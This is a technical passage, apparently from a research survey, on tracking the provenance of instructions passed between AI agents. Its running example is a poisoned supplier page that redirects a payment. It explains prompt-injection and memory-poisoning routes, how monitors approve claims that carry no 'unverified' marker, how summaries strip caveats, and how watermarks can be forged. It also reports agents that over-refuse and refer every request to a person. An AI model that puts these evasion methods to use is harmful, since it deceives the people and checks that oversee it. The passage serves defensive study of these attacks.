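The payments agent can rely on that label because its own company runs the software that produced it. If the instruction goes on to a bank's agent, the bank needs some reason to believe a label from software it does not control. The company could sign the text and the label together:

```json
{
  "text": "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81",
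  "label": {
    "integrity": "untrusted",
    "sources": ["user-request", "https://northfield.example/terms"]
  },
  "runtime": "company.example/agent-runtime"
}
```

The runtime is the software that runs the agent and computes the labels. A valid signature proves that the holder of the runtime's key asserted this label for this text. If the runtime keeps the key and the label away from the model, a thief's page cannot change the label, but the bank still has to decide how far to trust it.

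In the earlier example, the probability that a poisoned page had prompted the message was 18% without a label, from products of 0.002 for the page and 0.009 for the user's request. Suppose the runtime misses one poisoned page in twenty, and half of the messages that users genuinely requested have no web page in their context. A label that lists no web page changes the products to 0.0001 and 0.0045, so the probability drops to about 2%. A label that does list one raises it to about 30%. If label creep puts a web page on the labels of 95% of the genuine requests as well, the label doesn't help the receiver, because the probability is 18% whether or not it lists a web page.

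#### Which software computed the label

To use figures like these, the bank has to know which software holds the key and how well that software works. Even a well-designed runtime depends on many other parts. GitHub's agent system, for example, relies on the machine's hardware and operating system, the software that isolates its programs, a network firewall, a program that forwards requests to the model, and the MCP gateway. A fault in the gateway could produce a false label with a valid signature.

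With attestation from protected hardware, the bank could check which code was running, but a system that links companies does not necessarily provide it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), two organisations exchange only the public keys of the authorities that certify their agents. When a request arrives, the receiving organisation checks the sender's signature and certificate, then confirms that its own agent is running an approved model, tools and prompt, but it does not check what software the sender was running. Each organisation keeps its own list of approved software, so the bank would be relying on the company's judgement about its own runtime. In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of attested or tamper-protected records.

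#### What the labels cover

The bank also has to trust that no text reached the model without a label. In Microsoft's toolkit, a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted, and Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a system that checks labels when data moves through a special channel. But by default, an agent that has read the data in full can pass the same words to another tool as ordinary text, without the label.

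Labels also need to stay with information that an agent saves. If the research agent saves the account number in a file on Monday and uses it on Friday, Friday's context may not include the web page it came from. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line program for agents, stores each file's label with the file so that the label persists between sessions, but programs outside its protected area can still change the labels. The guarantees of FIDES and GitHub's system don't cover side channels, such as the timing of an agent's actions.

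#### What the labels mean

Even an accurate label can mislead if the two companies use the same word differently. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server labels content from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pasted a supplier's notice into a private repository, the server would label the notice as trusted, but the bank might take "trusted" to mean that someone had verified the account.

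*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) addresses a similar problem for MCP servers. A server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. Sectors can use their own names for the levels, which software converts to ranks, so "restricted" in the default scheme matches "secret" in the US government's. The receiver also lists the levels each key may sign for and rejects any claim above them, even if the signature is valid. The scheme does not examine the content passing over the connection, but the bank could apply the same kind of limit to message labels. It might accept "untrusted" from any runtime, but "trusted" only from runtimes whose methods it had reviewed.

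A list of sources is harder to translate, because sources have no ranking that both companies could share. The bank can look up a public web address, but `docs://contracts/northfield` is meaningless outside the company. The list may also reveal which contracts the agent had read. The company could send only the word "untrusted", which would protect its privacy but leave the bank with no page to check.

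## Can the source of a paraphrase be recovered afterwards?

Software that labels text while an agent runs has to list everything in the context as a possible source, because it cannot determine which texts the model used. An investigator with the agent's log can try to narrow that list afterwards by comparing a message with each text the agent had read, and testing whether the agent would have sent the message without that text. If the log is gone, a watermark may still show which agent wrote the message.

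### Rebuilding the path from a log

*Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, a program that audits an agent's log after the agent has finished. The log must contain the user's requests, every tool call and its result, every use of memory, and the model's intermediate reasoning. The investigator lists the sources, which are tools that can bring in strangers' text, and the sinks, which are tools that can do harm. In the Northfield case, the web-fetching tool is a source, and the tool that sends instructions to the payments agent is a sink.

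NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the log. Each tool call is a node, which stores the call's arguments, its session and the sources that may have reached it. Each link between two nodes records which source it carries, which test found the connection and the confidence of that result. When the agent uses a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to list candidate sources to test.

The graph also has to connect different sessions. When an agent saves text to its memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with the text and writes the graph to disk. When the agent retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores the labels. In the earlier example of an account number saved on Monday and used on Friday, the restored label would lead back to Northfield's site. NeuroTaint waits until the agent uses a sink before testing whether the page contributed, so retrieving the note does not trigger a report by itself.

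#### Comparing the texts

NeuroTaint compares the text sent to the sink with each candidate source in up to four ways, starting with the cheapest and most precise:

1. **A planted marker.** When a source tool returns a text, NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to it. If the string appears in a later action, the model must have copied it. A paraphrase would normally leave it out.
2. **Shared wording.** NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, ignoring anything in between, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
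3. **Similar meaning.** It compares the texts' embeddings. A cosine similarity of 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 if the text came from memory.
4. **Similar passages.** A planted line may be a small part of a long page, so a comparison with the whole page can miss it. NeuroTaint splits the page into groups of sentences and compares each one.

The second test is enough to connect the Northfield message to the notice. The notice has eight words and the message has twelve. They share three words in the same order, "Northfield's", "account" and "4417", which gives 3/8, or 0.375.

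But the threshold, which is low because tool arguments tend to be short, would also accept a false connection. Suppose the user had confirmed a different number with Northfield by telephone, and the research agent wrote "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 9920 before paying invoice 81". This message still shares two words with the notice, which gives a score of 0.25. NeuroTaint would report the page as the source of an instruction that contradicts it.

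#### Removing a source

Comparing texts cannot detect a page that only changes the agent's decision, like the late fee that led to an express payment in the earlier example.

When the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint tests one source at a time by replacing that source's text with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". It then shows a language model the original and changed histories and asks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

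*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step from an agent's history because the agent then faces a situation unlike those it normally meets. The placeholder partly avoids this problem, since a search that finds nothing is more common than one that never returns.

However, NeuroTaint's language model only predicts what the agent would have done, without rerunning the agent to check. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared such predictions with real runs of agent teams that had one member removed. The predictions generally overestimated how well the team would do, and so underestimated the missing agent's contribution. If predictions about web pages have the same bias, NeuroTaint will miss some of the pages' influence.

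It is possible to measure the effect of removing a source directly. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines a score that compares the probability of the same output with and without a source:

```text
score = average log-probability with the source
        − average log-probability without it
```

Suppose the research agent's model gives the words of the Northfield message an average probability (the geometric mean) of 0.7 with the page in its context and 0.1 without it. The score is ln 0.7 − ln 0.1, or about 1.9. If the page made no difference, the score would be 0. This calculation requires the model's probabilities for a given text. Commercial models typically do not provide these to outside users, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). For those models, an investigator has to run the agent again or ask for a prediction.

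### The results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint's developers found no existing benchmark that recorded whether a source had contributed to an action, so they built one, TaintBench. They acknowledge that this makes their results harder to compare with earlier work. TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half, text from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear, but the source is not meant to contribute.

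The developers compared NeuroTaint with their version of FIDES, the label-tracking system described earlier. They ran each scenario five times, using GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and took the majority result. Precision is the share of reported flows that were real, recall is the share of real flows that the system reported, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
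|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The results differ by type of scenario:

| Scenario | Number | Reported by NeuroTaint | Reported by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The source contributes** | | | |
| Planted marker copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
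| Content matched passage by passage | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision changed, no content carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other reworded content | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **The source does not contribute** | | | |
| Ordinary controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and output on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model could have written the output unaided | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint did well on repeated rewording, at 35 of 42, but it also reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the output was merely on the same topic as the source. These are the scenarios that test whether a detector can distinguish a paraphrase from an independent text on the same subject, and they are too few to affect the overall score much. If all 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this kind, and NeuroTaint had reported a flow in every one, its precision would have been 48%.

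The settings may also have improved the test results. The developers used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", compared with the usual 0.60. If those policies cover the scenarios without a flow, false alarms were less likely in the test than they would be in practice, where nobody knows in advance which cases are safe.

#### Why the comparison favours NeuroTaint

Once an agent has read an untrusted page, FIDES is designed to label even an unrelated email as untrusted. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm, and FIDES raised 94 such alarms on the ordinary controls. NeuroTaint checks for a connection in meaning or a change in the decision, the same criteria that TaintBench's labels describe.

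The tested version of FIDES also seems weaker than the one Costa and colleagues designed. A program that reported a flow in every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is better than FIDES's 0.522. The tested version reported nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which record unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems' F1 scores differed by at most 0.001.

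TaintBench's labels come from the design of each scenario, which two of the developers reviewed before the comparison. They do not record what the model used in a particular run. When the developers ran the agents with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, apparently in large part because the model often did not use the planted text. Those scenarios still counted as flows, so NeuroTaint was penalized for not reporting flows that may not have happened.

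### When the user had also mentioned the account

Now suppose the user had written, "Summarise Northfield's terms. Their new account ends in 4417." The page contains the same number, and either text would have been enough to prompt the message to the payments agent.

The user's second sentence shares two of its six words with the message, which gives 0.33 on the wording test, close to the page's 0.375. The small difference is no evidence that the model used the page. But NeuroTaint would compare the message only with the page, because the investigator has not listed the user as a source. It would then report the page without running the removal test, which it runs only when the text comparisons find nothing.

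If the investigator ran the removal test anyway, the answers would be:

| Text replaced | Would the agent still send the message? (original case) | Would it still send it? (user also gave the number) |
|---|---|---|
| The page | No | Yes |
| The user's sentence about the account | Not applicable | Yes |
| Both | Not applicable | No |

Replacing the page alone would suggest that it had no influence, even though the wording test pointed to it as the source. Replacing both texts shows that the agent needed at least one of them, but not which one it used.

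To run the last test, the investigator also has to find every copy of the number. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate this for long documents by having a model search for other passages that stated the same fact. Even after a reviewer had added copies that the original annotation missed, the search found only 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it picked were correct. Hiding every passage that contained the same key words or figures covered three times the area, and only about 27% of the additional passages were real copies. In the Northfield case, a search for "4417" might also return an order number.

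### Facts that the model already knew

A resemblance between two texts is weak evidence that one came from the other if the model could have written the second without the first, as in the earlier example of Germany using the euro. A rare detail, such as an account number, is much better evidence than overall similarity. A model that had never seen the number would guess its last four digits correctly about once in 10,000 attempts, so if only one text in the context contained 4417, those digits almost certainly came from there.

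For facts the model might already know, Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages it was given. They measured how often each method ranked a claim from memory above one from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best methods measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the exact word in dispute, and averaged about 0.79.

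Even these methods mainly detected which claims the model could have produced from memory. One model could produce 220 of the test claims without any passages, but when Abbas and colleagues put false values in the passages, it repeated the false values for 191 of those claims. At best, only 45% of the claims that the detector flagged as coming from memory had actually come from it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a rule for deciding from removal scores whether a passage was a source. With *k* passages, a passage counts as a source if its share of the total score is at least 1/*k*. Otherwise, it counts mainly as something the model already knew. This works poorly when two texts agree. Suppose the page scores 0.07 and the user's sentence scores 0.05, so their shares are 58% and 42%. The threshold for two passages is 50%, so the rule would classify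 the user's sentence as something the model already knew, which is hardly possible if the sentence gives a new account number.

### Watermarks in the text

Sometimes there is no log to examine. For example, when someone pastes an agent's answer into an email, the signature and metadata are usually not copied with it. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that encodes the agent's identity in its choice of words.

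A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and choosing among those with high scores. Implicit Execution Tracing adds a small secret bias to the scores. The bias depends on the agent's key and the preceding tokens. An auditor who holds all the agents' keys can check which agent's bias best fits each stretch of text. Where the best fit changes, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents.

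In a simplified version, each key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at every step and biases the choice of words so that the favoured share rises from 50% to 60%. A 200-word text by the research agent would contain about 120 favoured words under its own key and 100 under any other, and chance would typically shift these counts by about 7. The 12-word Northfield message would contain about 7 under the right key and 6 under a wrong one, a difference too small to identify the agent because chance would typically shift the counts by nearly 2. The real method uses graded biases and worked best when it averaged over 64 tokens at a time.

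Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in three patterns. It assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. They also measured overlap, which is the number of tokens that both the method and the true record assigned to a given agent, divided by the number that either assigned to it. The average overlap was between 0.81 and 0.84. The best method without a watermark assigned 73% to 77% of tokens correctly, and GPT-5 mini, when asked to identify the agents, assigned less than a third correctly.

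The watermark also helped identify which agent had caused a failure. One existing method identified the right agent in 54% of cases when the log included the agents' names and in 4% when it did not. Using the watermark to restore the missing names raised the 4% to 24%.

Light rewriting had a limited effect on attribution. Translating the text into French and back reduced the share of correctly assigned tokens by 2.4%, and going through Chinese reduced it by 5.3%. In these tests, the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended. Heavier rewriting weakens the watermark further. The method also assumes that agents cooperate, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the watermark.

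The watermark identifies the agent that chose the words. If Northfield's own agent had watermarked the notice, the research agent's paraphrase would have replaced those words with words carrying its own watermark. In a long enough message, the auditor could use that watermark to identify the research agent, which the signature already does.

### Watermarks in an agent's choices

Other watermarks mark what an agent does instead of what it writes. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, hide an identifier in the agent's choice of its next step. The agent first lists its options with probabilities, for example 50% for fetching a page, 30% for searching emails and 20% for asking the user. The software then uses a secret key to select one of three pools:

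| Pool | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Fetch a page | 20% |
| Fetch a page, search emails | 20% |
| Fetch a page, search emails, ask the user | 60% |

The hidden identifier determines which option in the pool the agent takes, with each option equally likely. Fetching a page has a total chance of 20% + 10% + 20%, its original 50%. The other two options also keep their original chances, so the watermark doesn't change how often the agent makes each choice. To read the identifier, a verifier needs the key, the listed probabilities and the context in which the agent made each choice.

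The method depends on exact records. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, report that in AgentMark's own test, only 16.8% of the hidden bits could be recovered after someone had reworded what the agent observed. Renaming a tool in the log causes a similar problem, because the verifier no longer recognises the choice. Their alternative marks groups of similar actions:

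1. The software groups tools by the meaning of their descriptions, so that `fetch_page` and `open_url` would probably be in the same group.
2. At each step, a secret key and the group of the previous action determine which groups are "green".
3. The agent usually chooses a green action from those it was already considering.
4. The owner counts the green steps in a log and compares the total with the totals under random wrong keys.

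Ji and colleagues tested this with five models on a set of tool-use tasks, combining 20 runs for each check and allowing false alarms 1% of the time. These are the shares of logs in which they detected the watermark:

| Change to the log | Marking exact actions | Marking groups of actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% |
| Tools renamed and descriptions reworded | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| Rewording, with 30% of steps also deleted | 3–8% | 21–34% |

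Marking groups worked even better in a household text game, where detection after rewording was 92% to 97%, compared with at most 1% for marking exact actions. The trade-off is that on the tool-use tasks, the marked agent made the same choice as an unmarked one only 72% to 83% of the time.

This watermark survives rewording of the agent's action log, but it does not trace a reworded claim to the page where the claim first appeared. A successful check would show that the log probably came from the company's agent, but not whether the agent was following the user's instructions or a thief's.

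Watermarks can also be forged, and Ji and colleagues describe them as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". In the best setting, secret grouping cut the success rate of forgeries that used new actions from 100% to about 1%. But an attacker who copied steps from genuine logs and linked them in plausible sequences succeeded in 76% to 98% of attempts.

### What the receiver can learn from an audit

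The payments agent's company can run NeuroTaint on the research agent because it owns both agents' logs. A bank that receives the instruction usually cannot, since A2A lets agents keep their reasoning and tools private. Sharing only the documents that support the instruction would not show how the agent reached its decision because, as Wang and colleagues point out, different runs can have the same supporting evidence.

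The company could run the audit itself and sign the result for the bank. In the earlier example, the products were 0.002 for a poisoned page and 0.009 for the user's request, so the probability of a poisoned page was 18%. Suppose the page was in the agent's context either way, and NeuroTaint performed as it did on TaintBench, where it reported 93.5% of real flows and raised false alarms in 8% of the other cases. If it reports the page as a source, the products become 0.00187 and 0.00072, and the probability of a poisoned page rises to 72%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls below 2%.

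Either result would be useful to the bank, but the figures depend on what the genuine requests are about. If users' requests also concern Northfield's account, they resemble the same-topic scenarios, where NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time. At that rate, a report would put the probability at about 17%, slightly lower than before the audit.

The company's signature would preserve the audit's result but not make it more accurate. NeuroTaint's confidence figure also calls for caution, because in the removal test it is only the number the language model outputs when prompted to rate its certainty.

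## Do receiving agents act on provenance information?

Suppose the Northfield message reaches the payments agent with an accurate note that the account number comes from a web page nobody has checked. If a language model decides whether to pay, the note is useful only if it changes the model's decision. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same claim several times and changing only the stated source or status.

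Provenance information has some effect. Kawada and Kellis found that cues about a source change how much weight a model gives to an answer. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports that a short label in front of an assertion can change how often a model adopts it. For the payments agent, the effect has to be large enough to stop a payment.

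### Approval with and without "unverified"

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested eleven monitors, which are language models that approve or refuse other agents' actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that are reasonable if someone has authorised them and risky otherwise, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's analytics. Each monitor saw every request in four versions:

1. **No claim:** the request alone.
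2. **Unverified:** the request with the note "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
3. **Bare claim:** the request with the note "this action is authorized".
4. **Verified:** the request with the note "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The table gives the average probability of approval. For the two models Hu accessed over the internet, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, this is the share of sampled answers that were approvals.

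| Monitor | No claim | Unverified | Bare claim | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
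| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the "unverified" framing, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 9% to 98%. Every monitor approved the claim about as often when its status was omitted as when it was described as verified, so omitting the status had nearly the same effect as falsely saying that someone had checked the claim.

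Several monitors approved requests even when the accompanying claim was marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of requests with no claim attached and 99% with a claim marked as unverified. Seven of the eleven monitors approved more requests with such a claim than with none. An honest sender who passes a doubtful claim to a receiver like these makes a bad decision more likely, even if the sender marks the claim as doubtful.

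The marker also made monitors refuse more harmless requests. Hu included 16 routine requests, such as adding a new employee to a team's calendar. The marker cut Llama-3.1-8B's approval of these from 70% to 40%, so part of its effect was general caution.

Most of these models are small and date from 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer, followed the marker when it was present and approved almost everything once it was gone.

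#### Naming a source or stating a status

The unverified version differs from the bare claim in two ways: it includes the word "unverified" and names the agent making the claim. To separate the effects of these differences, Hu tested other wordings on three monitors. With "requester-reported", which gives only a source, Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky requests, compared with 16% for "unverified" in the same test. An explicit warning reduced approval to 0% for all three monitors.

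*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that control access to a system. Their memory contained the false claim that a user called Alice was an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, and citing a forged "system of record" made no difference. Attributing the claim to a user changed the result substantially for only one model. When the memory instead described Alice's status as recorded but never verified, the models granted at most 1%. Kwon used only a few hand-built scenarios, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact rates.

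Formats that only list sources, such as SEP-1913's `attribution` field, may therefore have little effect on a model that reads them. If the payments agent reads "Source: northfield.example", it still has to infer that anyone who edited the page could have supplied the number. It doesn't need to make that inference if the message includes "nobody has checked this number".

### When a summary comes in between

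In practice, a receiver often reads a summary or a stored note instead of the original message. Hu passed the unverified claims through a small summarising model and then a second model that compressed them for memory. Three monitors decided on the result:

| Monitor | Risky requests approved, marker intact | Risky requests approved after both steps | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused after both steps |
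|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The two models in this pipeline dropped the caveat when they shortened the text, without any attack. In separate tests, five models that compressed notes for memory lost the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases, while summarisers lost it in 10% to 13%. The semantic laundering that Romanchuk and Bondar describe can therefore happen by accident.

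Restoring the "unverified" tag helped only partly. For each monitor, Hu added it to the end of the note in the 15 requests whose status had disappeared. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained between 41% and 69%, compared with 0% to 8% for the original marked claims. With so few requests, these figures are rough.

A better summariser kept the wording about status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet two monitors approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Its summaries tended to present the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat at the end. A summary of the Northfield message could similarly read "Northfield's account ends in 4417 and invoice 81 is due. Verification not available." This keeps the caveat but no longer makes clear that it refers to the account number.

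#### Telling the receiver to be suspicious

A company could instead instruct its monitors to accept only verified authorisation. When Hu tried this, the difference between unverified and bare claims disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests even when the note described them as verified.

Liao and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they gave five open models untrusted evidence that pointed to the wrong action. A written policy about which sources could determine an action cut errors from 14.9% to 9.5% overall. Mistral-Small's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. In another test with the policy in place, changing only the evidence's label from trusted to untrusted changed the models' actions in just 5.4% of cases. Most of the changes that affected correctness were improvements.

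### Five pages, one origin

A receiver may also have to work out the provenance from several sources. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice when apparently separate sources all depend on one. Each of its 100 scenarios has five web pages that agree on a fictional claim, for example that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204. Each page shows its citations, and every citation chain leads back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In 96 matched controls, at least two independent records support the claim.

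The first column of results shows how many of the 100 weakly supported claims each model presented as established. The other two columns come from a stricter test of 100 scenario pairs, in which all pages had the same neutral style and only the citations differed.

| Model | Claims with a weak origin | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
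| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The five models with the lowest rates in the first column still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported controls, so they were not refusing everything. In the stricter test, though, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the citations themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done well because the origin's own text sounded unreliable. A thief's notice on Northfield's page would sound like any other company notice, so a receiver that relies on tone would miss it.

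Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, when the worst performers were already old. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Age doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since o3 came out in the same month as GPT-4.1. A newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted none of the 100 weakly supported claims. In the stricter test, it accepted 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two.

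#### A list of citations or a conclusion

Jiao and colleagues then gave three models increasingly explicit help on 30 of the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 of the 30 claims as established when it had a complete graph of which page cited which. This fell to 6 with a list of the pages at the root of the graph, and to 0 with an explicit source type, such as a statement that everything rests on one unverified origin. The source type also eliminated the error in GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had needed less help.

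A model can also identify a claim's weak origin and later present the claim as established. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it identified the weak origin in 97 of 100 scenarios. But when it wrote a short briefing and then answered from the briefing alone, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its own source label to the briefing reduced this number to 3.

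### Results on current models

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested newer models on a task much like the Northfield case. An agent handles office work over 60 sessions and keeps notes about companies, including which accounts to pay. Some of the documents it reads contain false details or instructions, which may affect a request many sessions later. Motwani compared agents with no defence, agents that saw a label on each note saying whether it was trusted, and agents whose software also enforced the labels. The last three columns show how often the agent completed a request correctly without involving the user, in runs without an attacker.

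| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
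| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to stop four of the models from acting on untrusted notes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 never acted on a note when they could see that only untrusted notes were available. GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 145 of 214 cases, so a recent model will not necessarily respect a label. When trusted and untrusted notes were both available, all six models chose the trusted one if they used a note at all. The difficult case is when the only source is untrusted, as in the Northfield message.

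The false documents used simple, fixed wording and did not adapt to the defence. A determined attacker would probably do better against the first two kinds of agent.

### Prose, fields and checks in code

These experiments let us compare three ways to give the payments agent the same warning. The research agent could write it as a sentence in the message, its software could put it in a separate field for the payments agent's model to read, or ordinary code could check that field before any payment.

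A sentence stating where the content came from requires no new software, but every model that rewrites the message can weaken, move or omit it. For the sentence to affect what the receiving model does, that model must also detect it and give it enough weight.

A structured field avoids rewriting only if software copies it unchanged. When Hu put the status in a JSON field and passed the whole text through a summariser, Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in about 85% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 10%. When the status was in ordinary prose, Llama kept it every time and Qwen in at most 25% of cases. In LaunderBench, software copied the field, and four older OpenAI models then presented none of 400 weakly supported claims as established, while accepting all 384 well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence containing the same record worked equally well, so the benefit came from keeping the record intact,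 not from using JSON.

Stored labels also helped more recent models. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from either the user or another source. When the agents' notes left out the source, seven models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a complete system, labels stored with the notes cut such actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The researchers chose this system's model partly because it followed labels well in a preliminary test, so a typical model might do worse.

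A receiving agent that acts on provenance labels can be misled by false ones. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model to fill in the source type, it labeled 41 of the 100 weak origins as independent sources. The receiving models then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. If the thief's text could get the research agent's model to write "independently confirmed", a payments agent that followed labels more reliably would be easier to deceive.

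With the third approach, the decision no longer depends on whether a model respects the label. For the Northfield message, the rule could be:

```text
if the action changes bank details
   and the account number's label is not "trusted":
       stop and ask a person
```

Motwani's enforced labels work this way and stopped every attack except those the simulated user approved. The rule needs a separate label on the account number, because a label on the whole message would also block changes in which only the delivery terms came from a web page.

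*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared how coding agents record who said what when they summarise long conversations to save space. In five programs that first turned the conversation into plain text with speaker labels, document text carrying a forged label passed as the user's own words 87% to 100% of the time. The same forgery never worked in four programs that kept the speaker in a separate field. For the first group, Dabirsiaghi tested a check in code that compares the summary with what the user wrote. It caught 77% of forgeries and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content, while a rule in the summariser's prompt stopped 13% to 25% of forgeries.

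### The cost to legitimate requests

Companies do change banks, so a receiver that distrusts every outside message will obstruct honest suppliers. In Kwon's access tests, an instruction to distrust memory prevented every wrong grant, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. An "unverified" tag had the same effect on 0% to 74% of requests, depending on the model. Motwani cites a similar result from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), in which filtering an agent's notes by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

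The join rule described earlier can make this much worse. Zhan and colleagues also tried giving each note the strictest label of any source in the conversation, and according to Motwani, the agents then completed only about 5% of their tasks.

Motwani's enforced labels disrupted ordinary work much less. With no attacker, the share of requests that agents completed correctly on their own fell by 3 to 14 points, to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from an outside document required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. A company with twenty suppliers would therefore confirm each supplier's account number once instead of confirming every payment.

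The careful models lost more points, up to 30, when the labels were shown but not enforced. The software in that version merged the user's answer with older notes on the same topic and labeled the result "untrusted", so the model asked again. Of the 130 times Claude Sonnet 5.5 involved the user, 55 were about something the user had already answered. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate prevented this.

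An agent that can check a second source can decide without asking a person. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory of users' access rights, they made every decision correctly and referred none to a person. The payments agent could use a registry of confirmed supplier accounts in the same way.

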